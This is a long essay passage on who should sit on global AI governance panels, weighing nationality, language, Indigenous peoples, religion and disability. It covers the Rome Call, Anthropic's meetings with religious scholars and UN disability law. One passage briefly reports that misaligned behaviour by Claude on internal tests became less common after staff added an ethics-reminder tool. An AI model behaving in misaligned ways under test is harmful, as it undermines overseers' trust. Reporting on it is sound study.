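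### Nationality under the four criteria

If the criterion is structural disadvantage, only some nationalities have a claim. The United Nations panel cites a count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the main discussions on governing AI. It also cites an estimate that 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters is in the United States and 15 percent in China. People in most other countries use systems that their own governments can't inspect, which can keep them at a disadvantage even if nobody intends it. Canadians have little claim to a seat on this basis. But the disadvantage falls mostly on institutions, so a scientist who left a poor country at eighteen may have suffered little from it.

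Past exclusion is too broad a criterion to help here, since so many countries were once colonies. The list of 118 countries is more useful because it answers a question like Mansbridge's first, whether the group is present less often than expected. It doesn't show that anyone kept those countries out on purpose.

Nationality has little social salience at home, where nearly everyone a person meets shares it, but it matters a great deal at a border or in a visa queue. It also affects access to AI, because the largest American developers don't offer their chatbots in China, Russia or Iran. On a global panel, members who never thought about their nationality at home will find others treating them as examples of it.

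The clearest guide to when nationality matters is how much each group has at stake. The panel's report includes a map of how well AI serves each country's main languages, and beneath it the UN prints notes on the disputed status of Kashmir and of the Falkland Islands, which Argentina calls the Malvinas. A company faces the same difficulty when someone asks its chatbot who owns Kashmir. Indians and Pakistanis have far more at stake in that answer than Norwegians do, so a panel on disputed territory should include both. Kashmiris have more at stake than either, and a seat for each state doesn't guarantee them a place. Nationality also matters in deciding whether a model should follow a country's law on insulting the king or discussing homosexuality, but much less in deciding how blunt a model should be about a bad poem.

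A panel member in a national seat can also share a bias that the model already has. The panel's report cites a study of 37 countries in which language models gave more favourable ratings to countries with tighter state control of the media, perhaps because the models had learned from what those media published. If the government of such a country also nominates its panel member, the model and the panel will both reflect the official view. A journalist chosen without government approval would be more likely to notice this bias.

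### Language under the four criteria

Structural disadvantage gives language groups a stronger claim than nationalities, because models serve some speakers worse than others. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but according to the panel, developers train and tune their models for only a small fraction of them. The panel cites an estimate that over 1,000 languages already have enough speakers, data and digital access to be included. Even models built for dozens of languages do well in only a few, and recent studies find that the gap between dominant languages and others is not narrowing.

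Some of the failures are dangerous. In research the panel cites, machine translation into Tigrinya, which has between seven and nine million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned smallpox into syphilis, gonorrhoea into diabetes, and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. Models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. The panel suggests that safeguards may miss local forms of misuse, such as a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language.

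These findings concern accuracy and safety, which a company could improve by paying translators and testers. They don't show that Tigrinya speakers want different values in a model. A panel still has reason to include Tigrinya speakers, because somebody must decide how much error is acceptable before a company offers medical answers in a language. An English speaker who has never read a badly translated prescription may accept too much error, and a worried engineer may accept so little that Tigrinya speakers get no medical answers.

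Many minority languages also have a claim under past exclusion, because governments punished children for speaking them. Under social salience, results differ from place to place, since an accent that can lose someone a job in one city may go unremarked in another. Under stakes, people who speak no second language have the strongest claims. A Dutch user who gets a poor answer in Dutch can often ask again in English, but a farmer who speaks only Tigrinya cannot.

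Language therefore does well on most of the criteria, but there are too many languages to give each one a seat. According to the reference work Ethnologue, 23 languages account for more than half the world's people. Giving each of these a seat would fill more than half of a forty-person panel and still leave out speakers of nearly 7,000 others, including Tigrinya. Most of those seats would also go to languages that models already handle fairly well. It would be better to give the largest languages fewer seats and give some to people who have worked with several neglected languages.

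### A panel held in English

About 1.5 billion people, less than a fifth of humanity, speak English as a first or later language, and fewer speak it well enough to debate for a whole weekend. A panel that meets in English therefore excludes more than four in five people before the organisers consider any other criteria.

Selecting for English also selects for other traits. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 percent of a country's adults speak good English, and that 60 percent of them have degrees, compared with 5 percent of other adults. Graduates are then 10.5 percent of all adults, but a fair lottery among the English speakers would produce a panel with about 60 percent graduates. A quota for people without degrees would correct the proportion, but most of its places would go to tour guides, hotel staff and returned migrants.

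Organisers can pay for interpretation or reserve seats for native speakers of particular languages. Interpretation allows people who speak only their own language to take part. If forty members had forty different mother tongues, direct interpretation would need 40 × 39 = 1,560 combinations. Routing everything through English would reduce this to 78, two for each of the other 39 languages, but most remarks would pass through two interpreters and arrive late. Members also persuade one another at lunch and while redrafting paragraphs, and interpreters rarely cover either. Machine interpretation may soon be cheap for the larger languages, but a panel that used it for Tigrinya would be relying on the kind of system whose failures it had met to discuss.

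Native speakers who also know English cost less to seat than those who don't, because they need no interpreter, and for some purposes they are better judges. A nurse who reads English and Tigrinya can see that a translation has turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides", an error that a patient who reads only Tigrinya would miss because the sentence is fluent. But the nurse can't say with much confidence what the patient would do next, or whether the patient would trust a machine with the question.

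An expert body that checks how well models work in different languages should therefore reserve seats for bilingual speakers. A body that asks what people want from a model needs interpreters, or it will hear only from those who can already speak for themselves in English. When money is short, organisers could hold separate panels in several languages and translate only the conclusions. This would let each group talk freely, but it would remove the need to answer people from elsewhere, which was one of Young's reasons for bringing different groups together.

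### Peoples without a state

Allocating seats by country works worst for people whose community has no country. The UN estimates that there are about 476 million Indigenous people in some 90 countries, nearly 6 percent of humanity, which would be 2.3 of 40 seats by headcount. An organiser who gives seats to countries lets each country decide who fills them, so Indigenous peoples get no seats of their own. Counting by persons helps only if the draw happens to pick Indigenous people. Several members of the UN panel come from countries with large Indigenous populations, such as Mexico and Brazil, but a list of nationalities can't show whether any of them is Indigenous.

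Indigenous peoples have a claim under all four criteria. They speak most of the world's languages, and models handle nearly all of these languages badly. Many states took their land and barred them from voting. Their neighbours often treat them as a separate kind of person, and they have a lot at stake when a model describes their history or repeats a ceremony that was never meant for outsiders. But the usual way of choosing members for a global body tends to leave them out.

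They also have a claim on Kymlicka's ground of self-government, though it fits a global panel awkwardly. A treaty binds the state that signed it, and no AI company or UN body has signed one. Self-government also means deciding one's own affairs, which a single vote among forty on everyone's affairs doesn't provide. The right to self-government supports a stronger power over fewer questions, such as the right to refuse to let a company train on a people's recordings. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, for example, built its own speech-recognition tools for the Māori language and kept control of the recordings instead of passing them to a large company.

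An Indigenous seat would still help on general questions, and the UN already has a way to fill one without leaving the choice to governments. Its Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues has sixteen members. Governments nominate eight, and the president of the UN's Economic and Social Council appoints the other eight after consulting Indigenous organisations. Organisers of an AI panel could ask the same organisations to propose candidates. But one or two members would have to represent several thousand peoples, and a Sámi reindeer herder from Norway may know little about the Amazon. A larger Indigenous advisory group, with the right to put items on the panel's agenda, would represent more of these peoples than one extra seat.

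Kurds and other peoples spread over several states have a similar problem and fewer of these mechanisms. Between 30 and 40 million Kurds live mainly in Türkiye, Iraq, Iran and Syria. Each government can leave it to another to propose a Kurdish member, and some would rather nobody did. Legally stateless people, such as most Rohingya from Myanmar, have no nationality to enter on a form. The limit of two members per nationality doesn't exclude them, but no government is likely to propose them. An open call helps if it accepts applications in languages they can write, doesn't require a passport, and is sent to the camps and towns where they live.

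## Religion on global AI panels

Most Rohingya are Muslims, while most people in Myanmar are Buddhists. When Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh in 2017, it did so regardless of what each person believed about God. An organiser who asks about religion on an application form may want to know what people believe or which community others place them in, and these support different claims to a seat on a panel.

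### Beliefs or birth

Someone who sees religion as a body of ideas can leave it to the politics of ideas. Religious views about the soul or the care of the dying compete with secular views, and people can take them up or give them up. Christianity Daily's *Christianity's Global Share Declines, Still Largest Faith Group, Study Finds* gives figures from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, in which Christians fell from 30.6 to 28.8 percent of the world's population between 2010 and 2020, mainly because people left the religion. On this view, a panel needs to hear the main arguments, but it matters much less who makes them. A Lutheran scholar could probably explain Catholic teaching on abortion fairly. Many believers would prefer this treatment, because they think their doctrines are true and don't want others to hear them as reports from a subculture.

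Others see a religion as a group that people are born into and that outsiders recognise by a name, a style of dress or an address. Pew attributes Islam's growth in the same decade to natural population growth, according to Middle East Eye's *Islam is world's fastest-growing religion, new Pew study finds*. That fits the idea that people are born into a religion, although in some countries people also stay because leaving Islam is dangerous. On this view, a panel seat should go to someone who has lived as a member of the religion, whether or not she still believes.

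Northern Ireland is the standard example of religion as group membership, since even an atheist there may be regarded as Catholic or Protestant. Employers above a certain size must report the "community background" of their staff, and if an employee doesn't state it, the employer may infer it from the school they attended.

Phillips asks whether her argument should extend beyond gender, ethnicity and race, and raises religion in Northern Ireland as a possible case. In the rest of the United Kingdom, she says, politicians' religious affiliations are largely unknown and predict little except on a few issues such as abortion. She therefore doesn't conclude whether religion in general should count, so an organiser has to consider the question separately for each place.

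Phillips's exception for abortion matters more on an AI panel than in a parliament. Parliaments spend most of their time on subjects like taxes and roads, where voters can infer little about a member's views from their religion. A panel on chatbots' values is more likely to discuss abortion, assisted dying and insults to prophets. It may therefore need to hear religious views even from places where Phillips would not count religion as a divide. This is a reason to make sure someone presents the religious arguments, whereas in Northern Ireland no settlement would look fair unless the religious groups themselves took part.

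### Hindus and Muslims in India and Pakistan

There are about 2 billion Muslims and 1.2 billion Hindus worldwide. *Religious restrictions in the 25 most populous countries in 2023* (Pew Research Center, 2026) lists India, Pakistan, Egypt, Iran and Indonesia as the five countries with the highest overall levels of government restrictions on religion and social hostilities. Pew scores each country from 0 to 10 on two indexes, one based on 20 indicators of what governments do and the other on 13 indicators of what private people and groups do. The scores are for whole countries, and Pew warns that religious minorities may bear a disproportionate share of the burden.

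Hindus make up about 2 percent of Pakistan's population. Only a Muslim can become president or prime minister there, and between 1985 and 2002 non-Muslims could vote only for a few reserved seats. Pakistani Hindus therefore have a strong claim under both structural disadvantage and past exclusion. In India, Hindus are the majority, and Muslims, who are about 14 percent of the population, won 24 of the 543 elected seats in the lower house in 2024. Indian Muslims have a strong claim under structural disadvantage but a weaker one under past exclusion, because independent India never barred them from voting. To support the second claim, an organiser would have to rely on Mansbridge's allowance for strong prejudice. A "Muslim seat" open to both countries could go to a man from Lahore, whose faith is an advantage at home, rather than to a man from Lucknow, who is disadvantaged by his.

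It is just as hard to say whether Christians are a vulnerable group or a powerful one. In November 2025 gunmen attacked a church at Eruku in Nigeria, killing three people and kidnapping the pastor and some worshippers, according to St. Louis Review's *Pew report shows more governments cracking down on religion*. In England, 26 Anglican bishops sit in the House of Lords by virtue of their office. Christian Today's *Christians face harassment in over 160 countries as restrictions reach record levels* gives a Pew count of 160 countries in which Christians experienced harassment in 2021. That count doesn't settle the question, because Christians live almost everywhere and would rank near the top even if they suffered less than others in each country.

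"Persecuted faiths" is also too broad a category for allocating seats. Pew Research Center's *Harassment of religious groups around the world in 2023* (2026) reports harassment in 192 of the 198 countries and territories it covers, so nearly every faith could qualify somewhere.

The salience of religion also changes across borders, as Posner's study of the Chewa and Tumbuka suggests, and it differs from one faith to another within a country. People in Britain rarely notice that a colleague is a Methodist, but they notice a Sikh's turban. Four days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a man in Arizona shot dead Balbir Singh Sodhi, a Sikh, apparently taking him for a Muslim.

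A religious group's stake in a decision varies less between countries than some other grounds for a seat, because it depends on the group's doctrine and on what is being decided. Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions in both Peru and Poland, so a panel on medical advice has reason to hear from a Witness, whatever country they live in.

### Seats by size

An organiser who wants religion on the panel could give each world religion seats in proportion to its followers. Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025) sorts people into seven categories, including one for those who identify with no religion. The table uses Pew's shares for 2020 to divide forty seats, first among all seven categories and then among the six religious ones.

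| Category | Share of population | Seats, everyone counted | Seats, religious people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christians | 28.8% | 11.5 | 15.2 |
| Muslims | 25.6% | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| No religion | 24.2% | 9.7 | 0 |
| Hindus | 14.9% | 6.0 | 7.9 |
| Buddhists | 4.1% | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Other religions | 2.2% | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Jews | 0.2% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

How many seats non-believers get depends on whether the organiser treats "no religion" as a position or as a blank answer. Ignoring them would move nearly ten seats to other groups, including seven to Christians and Muslims. According to Evangelical Focus' *A world with more Muslims and 'nones'*, people without a religion are a majority in ten places, among them China, Japan, the Netherlands and Uruguay. Even if non-believers keep their seats, it is unclear who should fill them, because the category includes both a Japanese woman who visits a shrine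 every New Year and a Dutch atheist who thinks all such visits are superstition.

Small traditions get little representation either way. Baha'is, Daoists, Jains, Shintoists, Sikhs, Wiccans, Zoroastrians and followers of many folk religions would share about one seat, and a panel would need around 500 members for Jews to expect one. The large categories are also less natural than they look. In Business Standard's *To make artificial intelligence morally good, tech cos turn to religion*, the religious studies scholar Tomoko Masuzawa points out that the people who practised Buddhism and Hinduism did not see them as clearly bounded traditions before European scholars arrived.

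### Seats for local minorities

Another approach is to reserve seats for people who belong to a religious minority where they live, such as Hindus in Pakistan, Muslims in India or Christians in Egypt. Baha'is and Jains would gain most, because they are a minority in every country. Non-believers from devout countries would qualify, but those from the Netherlands would not, because most people there have no religion.

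Some of these people couldn't safely join a panel. Courts in Saudi Arabia can sentence people to death for leaving Islam, so an atheist living there could hardly be named as a member. Organisers could recruit exiles or accept anonymous evidence. They will also struggle to find out how the smallest groups are treated. The Wild Hunt's *Pew Report Finds Rising Religious Hostilities* (2026), an article on a news site for modern pagans, describes the effect on minority faiths as difficult to track.

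The bigger weakness of this approach is that it measures a group's power in its own country rather than over the company setting the AI's values. Young reserved seats for oppressed groups because she thought privileged ones already had a hearing. A Polish Catholic has a hearing in Warsaw, but this gives him no influence over a company in San Francisco, where the staff may include few practising Catholics and fewer practising Muslims. Mansbridge's first question is whether a group is scarce on the body itself, and by that measure he would count as missing. Seats for local minorities are easier to defend if the panel also draws some members by lot, since a draw will bring in believers from the majority without reserved places.

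### A check instead of seats

An organiser could also check that the panel discusses the main religious and secular views, without reserving seats for their followers. Before the panel met, people who knew the traditions would write down the positions relevant to its subject. Afterwards, somebody would confirm that the members had discussed each one. This works for religion understood as a body of ideas, and it treats religious and secular views alike. A tradition with only a few thousand followers could have its position considered by submitting a two-page statement.

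If a religion is represented only by a written position, though, no one from it is there to object when panel members misread it. In the same Business Standard article, the anthropologist Webb Keane criticises the picture of religion as a rule book, which he traces to scriptural religions, ultimately Judaism, Christianity and Islam. Written positions would distort faiths that don't see themselves primarily as systems of ethics. A list of positions on assisted dying would suit Catholicism, which has published several, better than a religion whose followers express it mostly through rites for the dead.

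For a panel that writes general rules, such a check will usually do more good than allocating seats by group size, because the panel mostly needs arguments. It would do little for the Rohingya, because their claim rests on how others have treated them and on their reasons to mistrust officials, and a panel can't learn either from a list of doctrines.

### Clergy, lay members and dissenters

Reserving a seat for a religion leaves open who should fill it. Clergy know the doctrine, and believers may accept a rule more readily if a bishop or an imam helped write it. But in Sunni Islam and Hinduism, no single office can speak for everyone. Catholic and Orthodox priests are all men, so choosing clergy makes it harder to seat as many women as men. Lay members know more about how people live with the rules, which Keane calls "messy, practical, ad hoc".

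Official leaders may also disown part of the group. Iran's parliament reserves five seats for Christians, Jews and Zoroastrians but none for Baha'is, whom the government persecutes and does not recognise as a religious minority. Pakistan amended its constitution in 1974 to define Ahmadis, who regard themselves as Muslims, as non-Muslims. Organisers who asked Pakistan's leading Muslim bodies for a nominee would not get an Ahmadi.

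Political theorists call people in this position internal minorities, meaning the weaker members of a group that is itself a minority. The feminist philosopher Susan Okin made the best-known argument about them in her 1997 essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* She argued that many of the customs minority groups want the state to protect concern marriage, divorce and children, and give men control over women. Those who ask for protection are usually older men, and much of the harm happens at home, where outsiders don't see it. She concluded that women should take a full part in any negotiation over group rights. She especially wanted young women there, because older women often have a position to lose if the customs change.

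Some of Okin's critics replied that she treated religious women as victims and underrated those who value their traditions and argue about them from within. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't weaken her practical conclusion. If young women in a faith mostly agree with its leaders, the leaders lose nothing when some of those women join the panel, and if they don't, the panel needs to know about the disagreement.

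The legal theorist Ayelet Shachar describes in *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001) how a state that gives a minority power over its own family law, to protect it from the majority, can also strengthen the group's leaders against its weaker members. In 1985 India's Supreme Court ordered a Muslim man to keep supporting Shah Bano, the elderly wife he had divorced. Muslim organisations protested that the court was interfering with their religious law, and the following year parliament passed an act that appeared to limit such support to about three months. Legislators had heard from these organisations, but divorced women had no comparable voice.

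Shachar would divide authority between religious and state courts, without abolishing religious authority or telling women to leave their faith. A religious court could decide whether a couple is married in the eyes of the faith, while a state court divided their property. Members who were badly served by one court could turn to the other at fixed points. Neither would have a monopoly, so both would have a reason to treat people well.

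An AI panel could divide its questions in a similar way. Under Orthodox Jewish law, a wife can't remarry until her husband gives her a bill of divorce, and some husbands refuse. Rabbis are the right people to ask how a chatbot should explain the rule. Women whose husbands have refused would know better what it should tell someone in that position, including which rabbis and lawyers have helped. If Judaism had only one seat, the panel would have to choose between a rabbi and one of these women.

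### The Rome Call

In February 2020, the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM, a UN agency and the Italian government signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, the first prominent agreement on AI between religious bodies and technology companies. Its six principles are transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed in 2023, and leaders of several Asian religions signed in Hiroshima in 2024.

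The later signatories could only endorse a text that a Catholic body had started with companies. The text is also too general to decide hard cases. A company could follow all six principles and still either allow or forbid its chatbot to write jokes about a prophet.

### Private meetings at Anthropic

In 2025 and 2026 companies began to ask religious thinkers more specific questions. Anthropic has done the most of this publicly. The New York Times reported in *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026) that Christopher Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who leads the team studying how the company's models work internally, began approaching religious thinkers in the autumn of 2025. His first choice was Charles Camosy, a Catholic bioethicist whom he thought "safe" to talk to about whether AI systems might be conscious, according to the longer extract in The Indian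 Express. The philosopher Peter Singer put them in touch.

About 15 religious thinkers, all apparently Christian, met Anthropic in late March 2026. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* reports that one received an e-mail and another came through a friend of a friend after Anthropic asked for names. A meeting in late April included Jewish, Hindu, Mormon, Sikh and Greek Orthodox participants. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* counts scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, but does not list the groups.

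Recruiting through friends of friends doesn't produce a representative body, and Anthropic doesn't claim to have assembled one. It was looking for expertise and found it mostly among professional thinkers. Phillips would expect such invitations to reach these people, and a lay believer or someone who had left a faith would have needed luck to get one.

Anthropic asked its guests what it means for an AI system to be good, which traits it should show, and how character holds up under pressure. According to Scientific American, the March meetings were also meant to refine what the company calls the constitution of its chatbot Claude, the written principles it uses in training. The New York Times reports that another purpose was to raise the possibility that the models are conscious. Many participants had to sign agreements not to reveal unpublished research.

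Such agreements are normal in business, but they make it harder for a group to hold its delegates to account, which is the main advantage of having delegates. Swami Sarvapriyananda, a Hindu monk, appears to describe his visit and his agreement in a video that Hindustan Times could not verify (*San Francisco dinner and 'morality push'*). His followers can learn from the video that he went, but very little about what he said on their behalf, if he saw himself as speaking for them.

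The Catholic ethicist Brian Patrick Green says in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Can AI be a 'Child of God'?* that some of the Christians wondered at first whether Anthropic wanted political allies, but that he found the staff sincere. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told Scientific American that it may make more sense to judge the companies by what they do than by whether they mean what they say.

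### The New York roundtable

In spring 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also sent representatives to the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable in New York, organised by the Geneva-based Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities. AP's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026) names five of the groups there: Hindu, Sikh and Greek Orthodox organisations from the United States, the Mormon church, and a body that represents Baha'is internationally. Two of these are small traditions that would be unlikely to get a seat if seats were allocated by size. AP's incomplete list contains no Muslim, Buddhist or humanist body, and four of the five organisations have their headquarters in the United States. The organisers plan further meetings in Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi, which may correct some of this imbalance.

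The aim is to set norms that companies will follow. Rabbi Diana Gerson, who took part, said that religious communities "see priorities differently". Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, thinks the exercise is at best a distraction. She suspects that companies hoped to find universal ethical principles, learned that there weren't any, and turned to religion to deal with the ambiguity.

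In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. Business Standard, which quotes him, also quotes Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar on Meta's Oversight Board, who fears that mixing traditions will "make sense of none". An average works for some things, such as how blunt an answer should be. But if one faith requires burial and another cremation, a chatbot that averaged them would not help a family of either faith.

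### What changed

Anthropic reports only one result in detail. In a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation, the discussion kept returning to mentors who act as an external conscience. Staff then gave Claude a tool it could call mid-task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Anthropic says Claude used the tool just before consequential actions, and that misaligned behaviour became markedly less common on several internal tests. The company doesn't yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from the pause to request it.

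Anthropic ran the tests itself and has not published the figures. Even if the results hold up, the tool makes a model follow its existing values more closely without changing them, and a panel of psychologists might have had the same idea. The results are therefore no evidence that it matters which religions were represented.

A Sikh or a Catholic could make that kind of difference in the wording of the constitution. Anthropic says it took advice from people of different traditions when it wrote the document, and hopes the newer conversations will inform it too, but outsiders can't trace any sentence to any meeting. Green told Scientific American that everyone in his meeting wanted to listen, but that they were left wondering what to do with what they had learned. Anthropic could answer part of that question by publishing, with each revision, the suggestions it received and why it adopted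 or rejected them. It could do this without revealing any research.

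## Disability and age on global AI panels

A panel with members from many countries will include a variety of languages and religions even if nobody plans it, because both cluster in particular parts of the world. But every country has disabled people, young adults and people over 65, so choosing members by country doesn't ensure that any of these groups are included. Forty members from forty countries could all be non-disabled professionals in their forties and fifties.

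For the same reason, a quota for disabled people or for an age group need not take a seat from any country. In proportion to their numbers, disabled people would get about six of forty seats, and those six members could also count towards the shares of six different countries. Organisers can fairly cite a lack of seats for not representing all 7,000 languages, but not for leaving out disabled people.

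### The UN disability convention

Disabled people can also point to a treaty, the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2006, and more than 190 states have joined it. Article 4(3), printed in the UN General Assembly's *Final report of the Ad Hoc Committee* (2006), obliges governments to "closely consult with and actively involve persons with disabilities", through their representative organisations, when they make policies to carry out the convention and when they take other decisions on issues relating to disabled people.

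The article's force depends on which issues "relate to" disabled people. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, the expert body that monitors the convention, reads the phrase broadly. Its *General comment No. 7* (2018) includes any measure that may directly or indirectly affect disabled people's rights, such as general laws and the public budget. If people disagree about whether a measure affects disabled people, the public authority has to prove that it would not do so disproportionately. This reverses the usual burden under the stakes criterion, where a group has to persuade an organiser that it has something to lose.

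The committee wants consultation to begin before officials have settled on a draft, and it wants organisations of disabled people to have the right to nominate members to standing committees and task forces. Afterwards, officials must explain how they considered the organisations' views and why they decided as they did. A company that followed these rules would have to tell the people it consulted what it had done with their advice, which some of Anthropic's religious visitors were left wondering.

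The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities binds states, and its committee's general comments interpret it but are not binding. An AI company in San Francisco has no direct duty under either, and the United States signed the convention in 2009 but never ratified it. Governments that have joined must act against discrimination by private companies, so they could require companies to consult disabled people. The UN could also apply that principle to its own bodies. Nearly nineteen years after adopting the convention, the General Assembly set criteria for its AI panel that included geography and gender but not disability.

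### Organisations "of" and "for"

In 1880 an international congress of teachers of the deaf met in Milan and voted that schools should teach deaf children through speech rather than signs. Nearly all the delegates could hear. Many schools in Europe and North America stopped using sign language for decades, and deaf adults had almost no say in the change.

The committee's distinction between organisations "of" and "for" disabled people is meant to prevent this. Disabled people must lead, direct and govern an organisation "of" disabled people and make up a clear majority of its members. An organisation "for" them provides services or campaigns on their behalf. The committee warns that such an organisation may put its own purposes first, as a charity that runs residential homes might when a government proposes to close them. Governments should give priority to the views of organisations run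 by disabled people.

Checking who sits on an organisation's board partly answers Starr's complaint that somebody has to decide which organisations may choose representatives, because it is much easier than judging whose views are authentic. But organisations can speak only for the people they reach, and a woman who loses her sight at 75 may never think of joining one. Phillips would accept her as a panel member without any organisation's approval. An organiser could let organisations nominate some members and draw others by lot.

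The committee makes an exception for organisations of relatives, including relatives of people with intellectual disabilities or dementia. Governments should consult these organisations too, but the relatives' role is to help disabled people speak for themselves.

### Evidence on AI and disability

Gerard Quinn, an Irish lawyer, was the UN's special rapporteur on disability until 2023, serving as an independent expert who reported to the Human Rights Council. *Rights of persons with disabilities* (Quinn 2021) describes several ways AI systems put disabled people at a disadvantage. Software that screens job applications often learns from the people an employer hired before. If few of them were disabled, the software learns a standard that disabled applicants tend not to fit. Other tools score video interviews for eye contact and vocal enthusiasm, and may misread someone who is autistic or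 has had a stroke. Timed online tests disadvantage people who use a screen reader, which reads a page aloud.

In one set of lending models, correct use of capital letters predicted repayment, which could lower the credit score of someone whose impairment affects spelling and typing. Austria's public employment agency used a program that gave disabled jobseekers a negative weighting when it estimated their chances of finding work, and the agency offered less support to people with low scores. By the time Quinn wrote, the agency had suspended the program pending a court decision.

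Quinn also lists benefits, such as speech-to-text software, navigation tools for blind people and signing avatars. His evidence on harms is mostly cases and published research, with few measured rates, and he knew of only a handful of formal complaints or legal actions. Rejected applicants seldom learn how a program scored them, so the small number of complaints is weak evidence of how common the harm is.

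He also wrote before ChatGPT appeared. In a 2024 experiment, Kate Glazko and colleagues at the University of Washington took a real CV and made versions that added disability-related credentials, such as a scholarship and an award. They then asked GPT-4 to rank each version against the original for a real job advertisement. The added credentials should have counted in the applicant's favour, but GPT-4 ranked the version with them first only about a quarter of the time. The experiment used a single CV and a long-outdated model, so it can't show what current systems do. But it isolates the cause better than Quinn's cases do, because the CVs in each comparison differed only in the added credentials.

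Better testing could fix many of these faults without a panel, but it couldn't settle whether a company should sell software that judges applicants by their faces. Quinn wants governments to consider a moratorium on facial and emotion recognition until they have audited its effects together with organisations of disabled people. He also asked the convention's committee to consider a general comment on AI. The 2025 agenda of the convention's member states included a round table on technology and AI, and the background note (United Nations, 2025) cites his report.

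### Disability under the four criteria

The convention's definition of disability comes close to including structural disadvantage. It describes disabled people as those with long-term impairments that may hinder their participation "in interaction with various barriers". Someone who wears ordinary glasses has an impairment but meets few barriers. Under this definition, AI can change who is disabled in practice. Good live captions remove a barrier for a deaf employee, while a voice assistant that can't understand a stammer creates one for a customer who used to talk to a clerk. According to the convention's preamble, most disabled people live in poverty. The committee adds that poor schooling, inaccessible transport and unemployment keep many of them out of the organisations that would represent them.

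Past exclusion, where dominant groups have made it illegal for people to represent themselves, also clearly applies here, and in many countries it continues. Laws still deny some people with intellectual or psychosocial (mental health) disabilities their legal capacity, the power to make decisions that the law recognises. Such laws can take away the right to vote. The committee reports that in many countries they also stop self-advocacy groups, which disabled people form to speak for themselves, from gaining legal status.

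Social salience works less well because it varies so much among disabled people. Strangers notice a wheelchair, but not epilepsy or dyslexia. Many people who fit the convention's definition don't call themselves disabled, so an application form that asks "Are you disabled?" will miss people who would report difficulty seeing, hearing, walking or remembering. The Washington Group on Disability Statistics, which the UN set up, has written a short set of questions about such difficulties. The committee recommends the Washington Group's methods but notes that they leave some people out.

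Disabled people have a good deal more at stake than others in how a chatbot talks about assisted dying, or about a pregnancy in which doctors have detected Down's syndrome. Their stake in how it writes poetry is no greater than anyone else's. The committee's rule on the burden of proof helps here, because an organiser who has never met a disabled user is likely to underestimate what is at stake.

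### Blind users, Deaf signers and people with intellectual disabilities

In 2023 OpenAI and Be My Eyes, an app for blind people, tested a version of GPT-4 that described photographs. Some blind users valued the descriptions of people's faces, but the companies restricted them over concerns about privacy and accuracy. People with facial differences may well have welcomed the restriction. Quinn cites evidence that some algorithms rated disabled people as untrustworthy because their faces did not match the standard built into the system. If a blind member held a panel's only disability seat, the concerns of people with facial differences might never come up.

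Disabled people differ in how they want a chatbot to answer. A blind user may want a long description of a diagram, while someone with an intellectual disability may want three short sentences and a picture. Many Deaf signers (the capital letter marks a shared language and culture) want to sign to a system and have it sign back. They often regard themselves as a linguistic minority more than as disabled, and the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises signed languages as languages. A panel organiser might therefore count a Deaf signer as representing a language group, disabled people or both. Settings that each user can change would resolve many of these differences, but somebody still has to choose the defaults and decide which settings to build first.

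Quinn observes that age is easy to record in a data set, whereas disability is more fluid and varied. He thinks data covering that full variety would be difficult but not impossible to assemble. A panel has room for far fewer people than a data set, and umbrella organisations could fill some of its places. The committee advises that they should speak only on matters that concern all their members and that the members have decided together. The International Disability Alliance, which includes the World Blind Union and the World Federation of the Deaf, could therefore nominate someone to argue that companies should test products with disabled users. It should not speak on whether a chatbot should describe faces, because that question does not concern all its members.

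A panel with six seats for disabled people could include a blind member, a Deaf signer, a wheelchair user, an autistic member, someone with an intellectual disability and someone with a long-term mental illness. With only one or two such seats, organisers would do better to invite other disabled people for particular subjects, and to give the permanent members time and money to consult people whose impairments they don't share.

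### The competence objection

In 1979 the political theorist J. Roland Pennock wrote, "No one would argue that morons should be represented by morons." He adapted the remark from a 1960 article by the philosophers A. Phillips Griffiths and Richard Wollheim, which also introduced the term "descriptive representation". Mansbridge reports that most theorists of democracy have dismissed descriptive representation with some version of Pennock's line. American psychologists adopted "moron" around 1910 as a diagnosis for what is now called mild intellectual disability, so the objection applies literally to some disabled people.

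Mansbridge thinks the objection applies mainly to microcosmic representation. In her view, reserving a few seats loses almost no talent if the group is large and the reason for its low numbers has nothing to do with the job. The six disabled members of a panel would come from a group of more than a billion people. A blind economist who gives up on an inaccessible application form is missing for a reason unrelated to the job.

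Mansbridge's reply only partly covers people with intellectual disabilities. She grants that elections could select against some people because of low ability itself, and gives Pennock's example. Her test therefore requires an organiser to say what the job is. Members of the UN's scientific panel have to weigh research papers, and someone who can't follow the papers even with help can't do that work. A panel on chatbot behaviour has different tasks, such as judging whether an answer about a tenancy agreement leaves the reader knowing what to do. People with intellectual disabilities are better placed than professors to say when an answer has lost them. They may also know more than most members about how it feels when someone humours them or decides for them, which is one way a chatbot can go wrong. Such a panel could still lose them because its briefing papers run to 200 pages, even though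 they can do the task itself.

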